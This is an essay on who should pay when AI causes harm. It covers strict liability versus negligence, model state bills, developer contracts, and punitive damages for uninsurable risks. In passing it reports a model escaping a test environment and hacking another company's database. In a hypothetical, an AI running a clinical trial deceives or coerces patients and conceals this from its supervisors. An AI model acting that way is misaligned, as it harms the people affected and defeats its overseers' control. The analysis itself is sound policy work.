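Weil's better reply is that if the benefits exceed the risks, customers should be willing to pay enough to cover the developer's liability. The dosage answers are worth $5 each on average, so users could in theory pay an extra dollar. This works when the people who benefit are the ones who pay and the developer can charge separately for the risky service. It works badly for a free chatbot or a flat subscription, and not at all for benefits to people who never use the model. Ramakrishnan adds that this has failed in real markets before. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, and he cites research that credits the industry's revival to a law shielding vaccine makers from liability.

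A negligence rule causes the same problem to a lesser degree. A cautious developer may still make its chatbot refuse too often, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for a defendant that wins. Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss weak claims early, which protects useful answers but will also stop some valid claims.

These points count most against making developers pay for every harm their models lead to. Ramakrishnan's other example is a model that teaches a beginner to code so well that the beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for the theft. Weil can accept that because his rule covers only abnormally dangerous activities, but someone has to decide which activities those are.

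### Is building a frontier model like blasting with dynamite?

A person who keeps a pet tiger pays if it bites a neighbour, however good the cage was. American courts apply the same rule to blasting and a few other activities. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an activity qualifies only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

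The risk condition is the easier one for Weil's side to argue. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares AI to blasting, where debris may land in the wrong place whatever the crew does. Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI counts as ultrahazardous because its creators admit that even they do not know what it can do. Ramakrishnan shares much of this concern and thinks it would be a grave mistake to dismiss the most serious risks.

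Common usage is a harder test. Training frontier models looks rare because only a handful of companies do it, but more than a billion people use AI. The Restatement's commentary suggests counting users, since it treats electricity supply as common even where a single company provides it. Dangerous capabilities are also spreading. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that within a year and a half open Chinese models would match the hacking ability of a model his company had just held back. If Clark is right, the case for calling such models uncommon is quickly getting weaker.

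Courts have also been reluctant to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, reasoning that the danger of a gun lies in how the buyer uses it. A developer could say the same when a terrorist misuses its model. The comparison helps a developer much less when its model breaks into a computer system on its own initiative, which is closer to the tiger. The traditional rule also applies only to physical harm, so it would not cover Weil's own example of the agent that steals identities. Ramakrishnan notes a similar gap in negligence, which seldom compensates purely financial loss, and would fill it by requiring developers to guard against agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if people did them.

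A legislature can ignore these precedents and declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous, but it would still have to say which models it meant. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that finds them in simple code. He argues that they differ only in how much harm each is likely to do, and that a negligence court already weighs likely harm against the reasons for release. He adds that this weighing can favour release, because once many hackers have such tools, publishing one more may help defenders most.

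Legislatures often draw rough lines, such as speed limits, without a deep theory of where danger begins. The certainty a rough line provides justifies its imprecision if the stricter rule is nearly always right for the models just above the line. Ramakrishnan's point about defenders suggests that the rule will be wrong for some of them.

### Products liability as a middle course

Products liability, the rules for defective goods, lies between the two positions. A maker is liable for a unit that leaves the production line faulty, however careful the factory was. It is also liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, but under rules closer to negligence. Under California's usual jury instruction on design, the victim must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, and the maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The victim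 does not have to prove carelessness, but the benefits that Ramakrishnan worries about losing still count. A federal trial court has treated a chatbot as a product, though the question remains open in most states.

These rules apply only to products that someone sells or distributes commercially, and Ramakrishnan shows how much that leaves out:

- **Internal use.** Developers run their most powerful models inside the company, largely to speed up their own research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. Nobody had sold it to anyone.
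- **Theft.** A thief might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a company that guarded them badly. The same could happen in transit. OpenAI staff, with armed guards, have carried the weights of one model to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked briefcases.
- **Private access.** A developer might lend an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is trustworthy.
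- **Open releases.** Some developers publish weights for anyone to download. If they do it for commercial advantage, products liability arguably applies. If they don't, it almost certainly does not.

Negligence can cover all four, because it depends on how the company behaved and does not require a sale. Courts could extend products liability to cover them, but this would extend other parts of the doctrine too. For example, everyone in a chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could be liable for the model's faults.

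Ramakrishnan also thinks that asking jurors to look for a defect can lead them to focus on the wrong thing. A developer chooses the instructions it gives a model, but much of the model's behaviour emerges from training without anyone designing it. If the developer's failing was too little testing, asking jurors about "an alternative design" will probably confuse them. The model may also be sound, but the developer's staff may miss signs that a customer is using it to plan an attack. If another AI model did the monitoring, the victim's rights could depend on whether that model counts as part of the product.

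Some products liability rules depend on what an ordinary consumer would expect, which is little help to a bystander who never bought the product. Because of these gaps, products liability cannot replace negligence. But victims can usually sue for negligence as well, so the gaps are no reason to keep AI out of products liability, and Ramakrishnan himself is open to including it.

### Draft laws for states to adopt

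In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills that any state legislator could introduce. The institute's policy researcher Alex Tsalidis is the named author of the stricter bill and the contact for both.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The reason, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is that developers benefit from the courts' uncertainty about these classifications. The bill covers models that can work across at least two areas of human thinking and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

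Victims would still have to show a defect, but the bill lists what judges must consider: whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer guarded against misuse and theft, and how thoroughly and independently it tested the model before release. Following industry practice would not be a complete defence. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against them.

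The list addresses several of Ramakrishnan's objections because it covers testing, monitoring and security as well as design. It does not clearly extend products liability to a model that a company has only used internally, so a court would have to decide whether it does.

The second bill adopts Weil's central idea. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would pay for catastrophic harm without any proof of fault or defect. The bill defines such harm as any of the following:

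- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run and control a model capable of such harm. The products bill has the same computing threshold but requires only one of the two conditions, so it could reach smaller companies. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Victims could sue regardless of their contract terms. A state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm was to critical infrastructure. This bill would exempt universities, ordinary users and companies that only build on someone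 else's model, though other laws would still apply to them.

| Harm | Negligence | Products liability | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on sale to the public encourages a user to kill himself | Liable if careless | Liable if the chatbot counts as a product and is defective | Liable only if the developer's models cause 100 deaths within a year |
| A model used only inside the company injures one stranger | Liable if careless | Not liable | Not liable |
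| A thief steals badly guarded weights and uses the model to kill 200 people | Liable if careless | Not liable | Liable |
| A carefully tested model kills 200 people in a way nobody foresaw | Probably not liable | Liable if the model is defective | Liable |

The ARCH Act avoids most of the difficulty of defining dangerous capabilities, because its main trigger is the harm that actually happened. But it may still cover Ramakrishnan's everyday examples, because the 100 deaths can add up over a year across all of one developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly contribute to 100 suicides or overdoses in a year. Its developer would then be strictly liable for them, and would have the same reason to make it refuse questions about medicine. Counting only deaths from a single event, or from one connected series of events, would remove most of this problem.

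Under the bill, a developer whose models cause $900 million of property damage without negligence or a defect would pay nothing, while one whose models cause $1.1 billion would pay for all of it. The bill also applies strict liability to harms too large for some developers to pay for. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives developers a better incentive to be careful about such harms.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore be more lenient than Ramakrishnan's negligence rule, under which carelessness is enough for liability. Critical harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of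 property damage, so the bill would reduce liability for harms of nearly the same scale as those for which the ARCH Act would increase it. OpenAI supports the bill, Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

### Where facts would help

Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or who think the proposals are politically hopeless. Ramakrishnan objects without doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe, so agreement about the danger would not by itself end the argument.

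Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The most important unknown is how much risk is left after a developer has taken all the care a court would require. If it is small, the two rules give developers nearly the same incentives and differ mainly in who bears the loss from a rare accident. If it is large, Weil's points about release decisions and research matter a great deal. Nobody has measured the remaining risk, how often models would refuse useful requests under strict liability, or how much of the models' value developers could recover through higher prices. Researchers could start to find out if several states adopted different rules, though a developer might train one model to satisfy the strictest state.

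No measurement can decide who should bear a loss when nobody was careless. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court held that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage, and that if he can't afford to, the machine is not worth having. Tilley (2022) reaches a similar result in *Just Strict Liability* by reasoning from what people owe each other. In her view, someone who gives a machine a task that calls for human attention has failed the people affected, even if the choice was reasonable, and owes them compensation.

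Weil and Ramakrishnan both argue mainly from consequences. Weil would even send part of some damages to an AI safety fund instead of the victims, which makes sense if damages are meant to deter companies but is hard to justify if they are meant to compensate the injured. Ramakrishnan accepts that some injured people should go without compensation so that others can keep the benefits of AI. Someone could agree with all of his predictions and still think this outcome unfair to the injured.

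## Who should pay: the developer, the deployer or the user?

Several parties may be involved when an AI model injures someone. A developer trains the model, a software company builds a diagnostic assistant on it, a hospital buys the assistant and a doctor follows its advice. If the advice is wrong and harms a patient, any of them might have prevented the harm, and the law has to decide which of them pays.

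### The cheapest precaution

Guido Calabresi, the judge in the *Zuchowicz* case, was a law professor when he wrote *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In it, he argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose double-checking the assistant's advice would cost a hospital $2,000 a year, while retraining the model to remove the fault would cost the developer $600,000. The hospital is the cheapest cost avoider if no other hospital uses the model, but if 1,000 hospitals use it, retraining costs $600 for each and the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

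Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that private bargains can make up for a law that makes the wrong party liable. If the developer is liable but a check by the hospital is the cheapest precaution, the developer can pay the hospital to check. A liable hospital can likewise pay the developer to retrain the model if that is cheaper. When bargaining is easy, the cheaper party takes the precaution under either rule, and the law decides only who bears the expense. But the patient has no part in these bargains, so the law still has to make the developer or the hospital liable, or neither has a reason to pay for a precaution.

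Both ideas are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The developer knows how it trained the model but cannot foresee every way customers will use it, while the hospital knows its patients but cannot inspect the training. The cheapest avoider may therefore change from one mistake to the next. It might be the developer when the model invents a drug, and the hospital when the model's advice ignores the hospital's own prescribing rules. Bargaining is also difficult, because a hospital cannot easily tell whether the developer has done the work it paid for, and each of the 1,000 hospitals would prefer the others to pay.

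### When buyers can't see how reliable a model is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a buyer who cannot see how much a developer has spent on accuracy. Hallucinations are false outputs that sound plausible and confident. An operator in the model, such as an engineer or a doctor, must decide whether to go ahead with a risky project.

The paper includes a numerical example, restated here in thousands of dollars. The project earns the operator $4,000 but has a 30% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe project does $20,000 of harm to other people and $4,000 of damage to the operator's reputation. With no further information, the project is not worth doing, because the expected loss, including harm to others, is $7,200, which exceeds the $4,000 it earns.

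The operator can buy an AI system that advises on whether the project is safe. The system is reliable with some probability, in which case its advice is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. Everyone knows the technology's baseline reliability. The developer privately decides how much to spend on improving it, then sets a price, and the operator decides whether to buy. If the advice is favourable, the operator can spend $200 on a check that catches 80% of hallucinations before deciding whether to go ahead.

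If the operator is liable for the harm to others, it bears the full cost of a bad decision, so it checks whenever checking is worthwhile for society. In the example, it ignores a system that is less than about 14% reliable, checks one between 14% and 89%, and trusts a more reliable one without checking. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because buyers cannot see an improvement and so will not pay extra for it, and the developer does not pay for the mistakes.

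If the developer is liable, it improves the system, but the operator stops checking because it now risks only its reputation, an expected loss of at most $1,200 on a project that earns $4,000. The table applies the paper's formulas to three baselines. The joint gain is what the developer and operator together earn after one of them has compensated the victims.

| Baseline reliability | If the operator is liable | If the developer is liable |
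|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays at 50%, operator checks, joint gain $1,120 | Rises to 63%, no check, joint gain $987 |
| 80% | Stays at 80%, operator checks, joint gain $2,044 | Rises to 89%, no check, joint gain $2,189 |
| 90% | Stays at 90%, no check, joint gain $2,360 | Rises to 98%, no check, joint gain $2,601 |

Developer liability becomes the better rule once baseline accuracy exceeds about 65%. Checks catch fewer mistakes as mistakes become rarer, but each check still costs $200. Above 89%, the operator stops checking even when it is liable, so under operator liability neither the operator nor the developer takes precautions. For low-risk projects, which would be worth doing without any advice, the operator behaves the same under both rules, so developer liability is always better.

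An operator with more reputation to lose may check the AI's advice even when the developer would pay the victims. But developer liability can also make such an operator too cautious. Checking saves the operator less money when the developer is liable, so it may no longer be worth the cost. The operator then does not use the AI at all, because it will not risk its reputation on unchecked advice. Better checking can also do harm, because a developer that expects operators to catch most mistakes may spend too little on preventing them.

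De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the operator liable if it didn't check, and the developer liable if the operator did. This encourages checking, but some operators would check only to escape liability, and they would have to prove in court that they had checked. Once the system was so accurate that operators stopped checking, the developer would escape liability and stop improving it. Splitting liability between the two gives both the right incentive, but a weaker one.

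The economic model assumes a single representative operator, but a real developer can spread the cost of an improvement over many customers, which strengthens the case for making the developer pay. But a general-purpose AI model may be very reliable at one task and poor at another, so the best liability rule could differ between two customers using the same AI model. A court would have to know how reliable the AI model was at the task in question.

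Coase's result holds again if buyers can see how reliable the system is. They then pay more for a more reliable one, the developer invests to earn the higher price, and operator liability gives the best outcome. Independent tests of models could therefore give developers some of the incentive to invest that developer liability provides in the example.

### Careless customers, criminals and public weights

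Ramakrishnan imagines a university that fine-tunes its own copy of a developer's model, training it further on specialised data, to diagnose rare diseases. It does this carelessly, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He thinks the university may properly be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. Calabresi's test leads to the same answer, since the university chose the data and could have tested the result. Courts already protect the maker of a sound component when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product, partly because the component maker cannot insure against every possible use.

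Anthropic has written a similar division into its contracts. Its *Service Specific Terms* treat fine-tuning data as the customer's content. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customer supplied, with exceptions for matters such as Anthropic's own violations of law. Responsibility is harder to assign when fine-tuning brings out a fault that was already in the model. The university could argue that the developer should have found the fault and warned the university, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

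When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal ought to pay, but the police may not catch him and he may have no money, so the victim is likely to sue the developer instead. Ramakrishnan describes a model that makes sending emails so efficient that a malware peddler reaches many more computers. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing the model. American courts have similarly held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

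The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan finds a complete exemption for models indefensible, and he is right at least about models that developers run on their own servers. Unlike a car dealer after a sale, such a developer can see suspicious requests and cut the user off. Sometimes a deployer is better placed to do this, because only it knows who its customers are.

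A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this kind of monitoring. It cannot withdraw the model, and anyone who downloads it can train the safeguards out of it. The developer therefore has to take all its precautions before release. If a downloaded model falsely calls someone an arsonist, for example, Ramakrishnan thinks the victim should plausibly have a claim if the developer took no care at all. He is much less sure when the developer installed safeguards and a stranger removed them, because liability might make open publication unaffordable. Outside researchers would then lose access to models they need to inspect, and the largest companies would face less competition.

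A developer can find out before release how easily others could remove a model's safeguards. If removing them takes an afternoon and the model could help someone make a pathogen, the safeguards are a poor precaution. Not publishing the weights may be the easiest way to avoid that harm.

### Treating an AI agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised them. Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should be liable in the same way for an algorithm that it substantially controls and benefits from. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), would compare an AI's conduct with a person's and, once AI is safer, judge people by its standard. Both proposals resemble negligence rules in that liability depends on whether the AI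 behaved reasonably, but the company's liability is strict because its own care is no defence.

Ramakrishnan first objects that an employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the job. If an AI agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation and defrauds someone, the fraud probably falls outside that scope. Once strangers have downloaded a model, it no longer works for its developer. He compares the developer to a charity that trains a young man who later commits a wrong while working for someone else.

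He also thinks that asking whether the model was careless is the wrong question. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database the developer had attached, the chatbot may have behaved reasonably, although the developer did not. In another of his examples, a user talking to one of a developer's models shows signs of being suicidal, and a week later a different model from the same developer tells her the height of nearby buildings. Neither model was clearly careless, but the developer could have connected the two conversations.

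It's also unclear what standard a model should meet. Comparing a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors works until most doctors use the model, when the comparison becomes circular. Ramakrishnan sees no natural group of people to compare with a general household assistant that burns down a house.

Most of these objections are weaker if victims can also sue for negligence. But Ramakrishnan finds that even then, vicarious liability gives developers a bad incentive. A developer might prevent misuse by training a model to refuse suspicious requests or by verifying users' identities. It has a reason to prefer refusals, which make the model itself look careful, even if identity checks would prevent more harm.

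He grants that vicarious liability has one advantage, which is that it would cover wrongs that negligence law mostly ignores. If a shop's security AI wrongly locks in a customer, for example, existing law generally gives her no claim against a developer that failed to test it. But the duty he wants negligence law to impose on developers whose agents commit fraud would cover such wrongs too. He prefers that duty, partly because a careless testing firm or data supplier may also be to blame, and neither resembles an employer.

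The comparison with employment suits deployers better. A company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent sets the agent's tasks and saves the clerk's wages, so it should be liable for harm the agent causes whenever it would have been liable had the clerk caused it. Existing law already largely achieves this. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer.

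### What the contracts provide

Developers use their contracts to leave most of the risk with customers. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, business customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy. OpenAI's services agreement has the same wording, and its *Service terms* apply a similar rule to people who build customised versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic requires its business customers to decide whether an output is suitable and whether a person should review it, and to warn their own users to check factual claims.

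Anthropic offers its outputs "as is", excludes lost profits and limits most claims to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a customer that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a mistake could recover at most $50,000. The trade publication Reworked found that every major supplier of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy, and that they typically cap damages in the same way. Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents that act for consumers, surveyed four consumer products and found that all of them left the risk with the user, and that paying for a subscription made little difference.

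Businesses that AI agents deal with also protect themselves from liability. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* reports that the bank Chase holds whoever deploys an agent on its site responsible for the agent's errors, even when the agent exceeds its authority.

Suppliers accept some legal risk. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that its outputs infringe intellectual property, and Microsoft made a similar promise about copyright in 2023. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can reassure buyers who cannot see how careful the developer has been, because it gives the developer a reason to be careful. A developer could offer the same protection against hallucinations. This is not a standard term, perhaps because the risk is hard to price, or just because customers buy without it.

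The policy writer Dean Ball wants to rely much more on contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each business customer, with the developer covering more of a florist's risk than a hospital's. Developers that took part would be immune from tort claims. Ball excludes catastrophes from the scheme and thinks it would need disclosure rules so that customers could judge the models.

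One reader objected that the main dispute concerns injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for them, but both parties would save money by keeping it low. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, so they would still have to decide how much a developer or its customer owes a stranger.

### Limits on shifting the blame

A contract between a developer and a hospital does not bind the patient, who can still sue both. Some laws also limit what a company can impose on its own customers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 states, lets customers undo some mistaken transactions made through an automated agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) stresses that companies cannot remove this right by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum, in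 *From Chatbot to Checkout*, therefore advises companies to add confirmation prompts and purchase limits. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would restrict the terms developers use to limit their liability.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, including cases in which chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026 would go further for one kind of harm, exposing both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack other systems.

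AB 316 does not specify which defendant should pay. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In the case of the misdiagnosed patient, the developer, the software company and the hospital could each blame the other two, and a jury could divide the damages among them. The developer could also argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake, a defence that may matter more than the one California abolished, because even developers cannot fully predict how their models will behave.

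## What can liability do when the harm exceeds everything the company owns?

A jury can split the damages for a misdiagnosis among a developer, a software company and a hospital, which together can probably pay them. But if a company that owns $5 billion causes $200 billion in harm, its victims can't collect most of the damages from it. A company that would go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to limit the harm any further.

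Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they might cause. If someone owns $30,000, causing $100,000 of damage costs him no more than causing $30,000. Shavell also considers an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear power station. An accident there might do billions of dollars of damage, but the company would risk only its $100 million. It may therefore build a station that society would be better off without, and then spend too little on running it safely.

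A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion harm

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of damage. With no safety programme, the chance of this is 2%. A basic $10 million programme cuts it to 1%, an advanced $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a comprehensive $200 million programme to 0.1%.

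The table uses his figures to show which programme the developer would choose if it wanted only to minimise its expected costs. He does not calculate this himself. If the disaster happens and the developer is liable, it loses all $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Expected cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Developer's cost under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
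|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. It costs $200 million and leaves $200 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme instead, because the comprehensive one would cost it $145 million more, even though it would save society about $1.6 billion.

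A developer that owns $5 billion can lose only that much, even if a disaster does $200 trillion of damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that owns less than $1 trillion and has two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to give up the extra profit, because either disaster would take everything it owns.

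Richer companies have more to lose. On the figures in the table, a strictly liable developer would choose the advanced programme if it owned more than $8 billion and the comprehensive one if it owned more than $37.5 billion. Google owns far more than that, but even a very rich company has too little incentive to take precautions if the possible disaster is large enough. Suppose a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage, and spending another $1 billion on precautions would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. This would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm. A company with $300 billion would save only $270 million in expected liability, so it would not spend the $1 billion.

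### How much negligence helps

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives developers a stronger incentive to take care when the harm would exceed everything they own, for a reason that Shavell's paper also gives. Under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely that a company will have to pay. Under negligence, a company that takes enough care does not have to pay at all, so the reward for care is larger.

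This works in the example if courts require only the advanced programme. The developer can then avoid liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic programme, including liability. But a court applying the Hand test would require the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Meeting that standard would cost the developer $200 million, so it would do better to buy the basic programme and accept the $50 million expected liability.

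If the negligence standard is set at the level that is best for society, a developer complies only if it owns about $30 billion or more. A developer that owns less makes the same choice under negligence as under strict liability. This standard therefore does better than strict liability only for developers that own between about $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

Ramakrishnan claims only that negligence gives a "significant rational incentive" to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes, and that its strength depends on how closely the court's judgment follows the reduction in risk. He is right about the advanced programme. If a developer with only the basic programme is sure to lose in court, it prefers the advanced one as long as this cuts its chance of losing below 40%. The incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme is too weak whatever the court does, because a developer that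 can limit its expected costs to $60 million would not pay $200 million even for guaranteed immunity.

He also argues that a negligence rule gives cautious people inside a company more influence. The chief lawyer can tell the managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make this argument, so more decisions may fall to business staff and programmers who worry less about risk. This could matter in a real company, and so could the managers' own fear of bankruptcy, which might make them spend more under either rule than the table predicts.

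Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue against the general claim that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence if care costs money. In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money, so it leaves the injurer's wealth unchanged. A developer that pays for safety has less left for victims to collect, so they bear part of the cost of its care. In Ramakrishnan's example, this changes the strictly liable developer's costs by at most $250,000, which is too little to affect its choice.

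Besides choosing between the two rules, Shavell considers having the state allow only companies with enough assets to carry out a dangerous activity. He gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are unlikely, causes only about $100,000 of expected harm. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people with less who would willingly pay the $100,000. For AI, a $37.5 billion minimum would leave development to a few giant companies. Safety regulations can force a company with few assets to take particular precautions, but they do not charge it for the remaining risk, so it may still do too much of the dangerous activity. Legislators could also require insurance, offer state backing or make executives personally liable. Punitive damages would instead work through ordinary lawsuits.

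### Paying for the harm that escapes

Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula sets the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer will have to pay. In an example from Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), a violation with a 25% chance of punishment carries a penalty of four times the harm. Craswell also shows that the formula does not give the best penalty under every system of setting penalties.

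For example, suppose criminals use a model to do $1 million of damage to each of four companies, and only one of them can trace the attack to the developer. If the developer is liable and pays that company $4 million, its payment equals the total harm.

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Calandrillo (2010) argues that this requirement has no good justification, because a company that escapes liability by luck also pays too little. He thinks punishing a company just because its behaviour was offensive can deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell add that a punitive award against a corporation often punishes its shareholders and customers instead of the employees who were to blame.

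### Weil's charge for the disaster that did not happen

Weil applies the same reasoning to what he calls uninsurable risks, meaning harms so large that no court award or insurance policy could compensate the victims. These include human extinction, but also a disaster that kills a million people and bankrupts the company responsible. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. He would start by assuming a low limit and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover.

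Nobody can collect a judgment for an uninsurable harm after it happens, however large the multiplier. Weil therefore wants courts to collect the money earlier, when a smaller, related accident leads to a lawsuit. His example is an AI system running a company's clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing patients, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and does not tell its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will break the rules to reach its goal, and the company could not have been sure beforehand that the harm would be so limited. Weil wants the company to pay for the patients' injuries and for the risk of a much worse outcome.

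His formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff a share S of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable harm the developer should have expected when it trained and released the system, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible disaster by its probability and adding the results. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. A patient whose compensation is 1% of CT would therefore start with 1% of N.

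The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury relates to the possible disaster. EP measures how far the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If measures that halve the patient's danger also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. So a patient whom the system deceived would receive more than someone it overcharged through a simple billing error.

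In Weil's example, training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The punitive damages across all the related cases would total a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. Filan notes that US regulators value a life at about $10 million, though Weil says courts tend to use lower figures. At $10 million a life, the damages would come to $80 billion for the 8 billion people now alive, without counting future generations.

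The proposal would work well for Ramakrishnan's developer. With the basic programme, there is a 1% chance of $200 billion of damage, of which victims could collect only $5 billion, so the expected uncompensated harm is 1% of $195 billion, or $1.95 billion. It falls to $975 million with the advanced programme and $195 million with the comprehensive one. If a smaller accident were certain to happen first and the jury charged these amounts, the developer's costs would be almost the same as society's, and it would choose the comprehensive programme. It would do so even if the smaller accident had only a 20% chance, because its expected costs would then be $450 million for the basic programme, $270 million for the advanced and $244 million for the comprehensive.

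A court cannot collect more than a company owns, even if it charges the company for a risk before any harm occurs. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay for a $200 billion disaster, but it can pay $2 billion in advance for a 1% chance of one. Most companies, including this one, could not pay $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

### Whether American courts could award it

Weil thinks courts could easily extend strict liability to AI, but that his punitive damages would require a much bigger change, because courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He told Filan that judges are unlikely to do this, and noted that they had not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's advice in the decades since it appeared. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such a change would affect all of tort law, not just AI cases.

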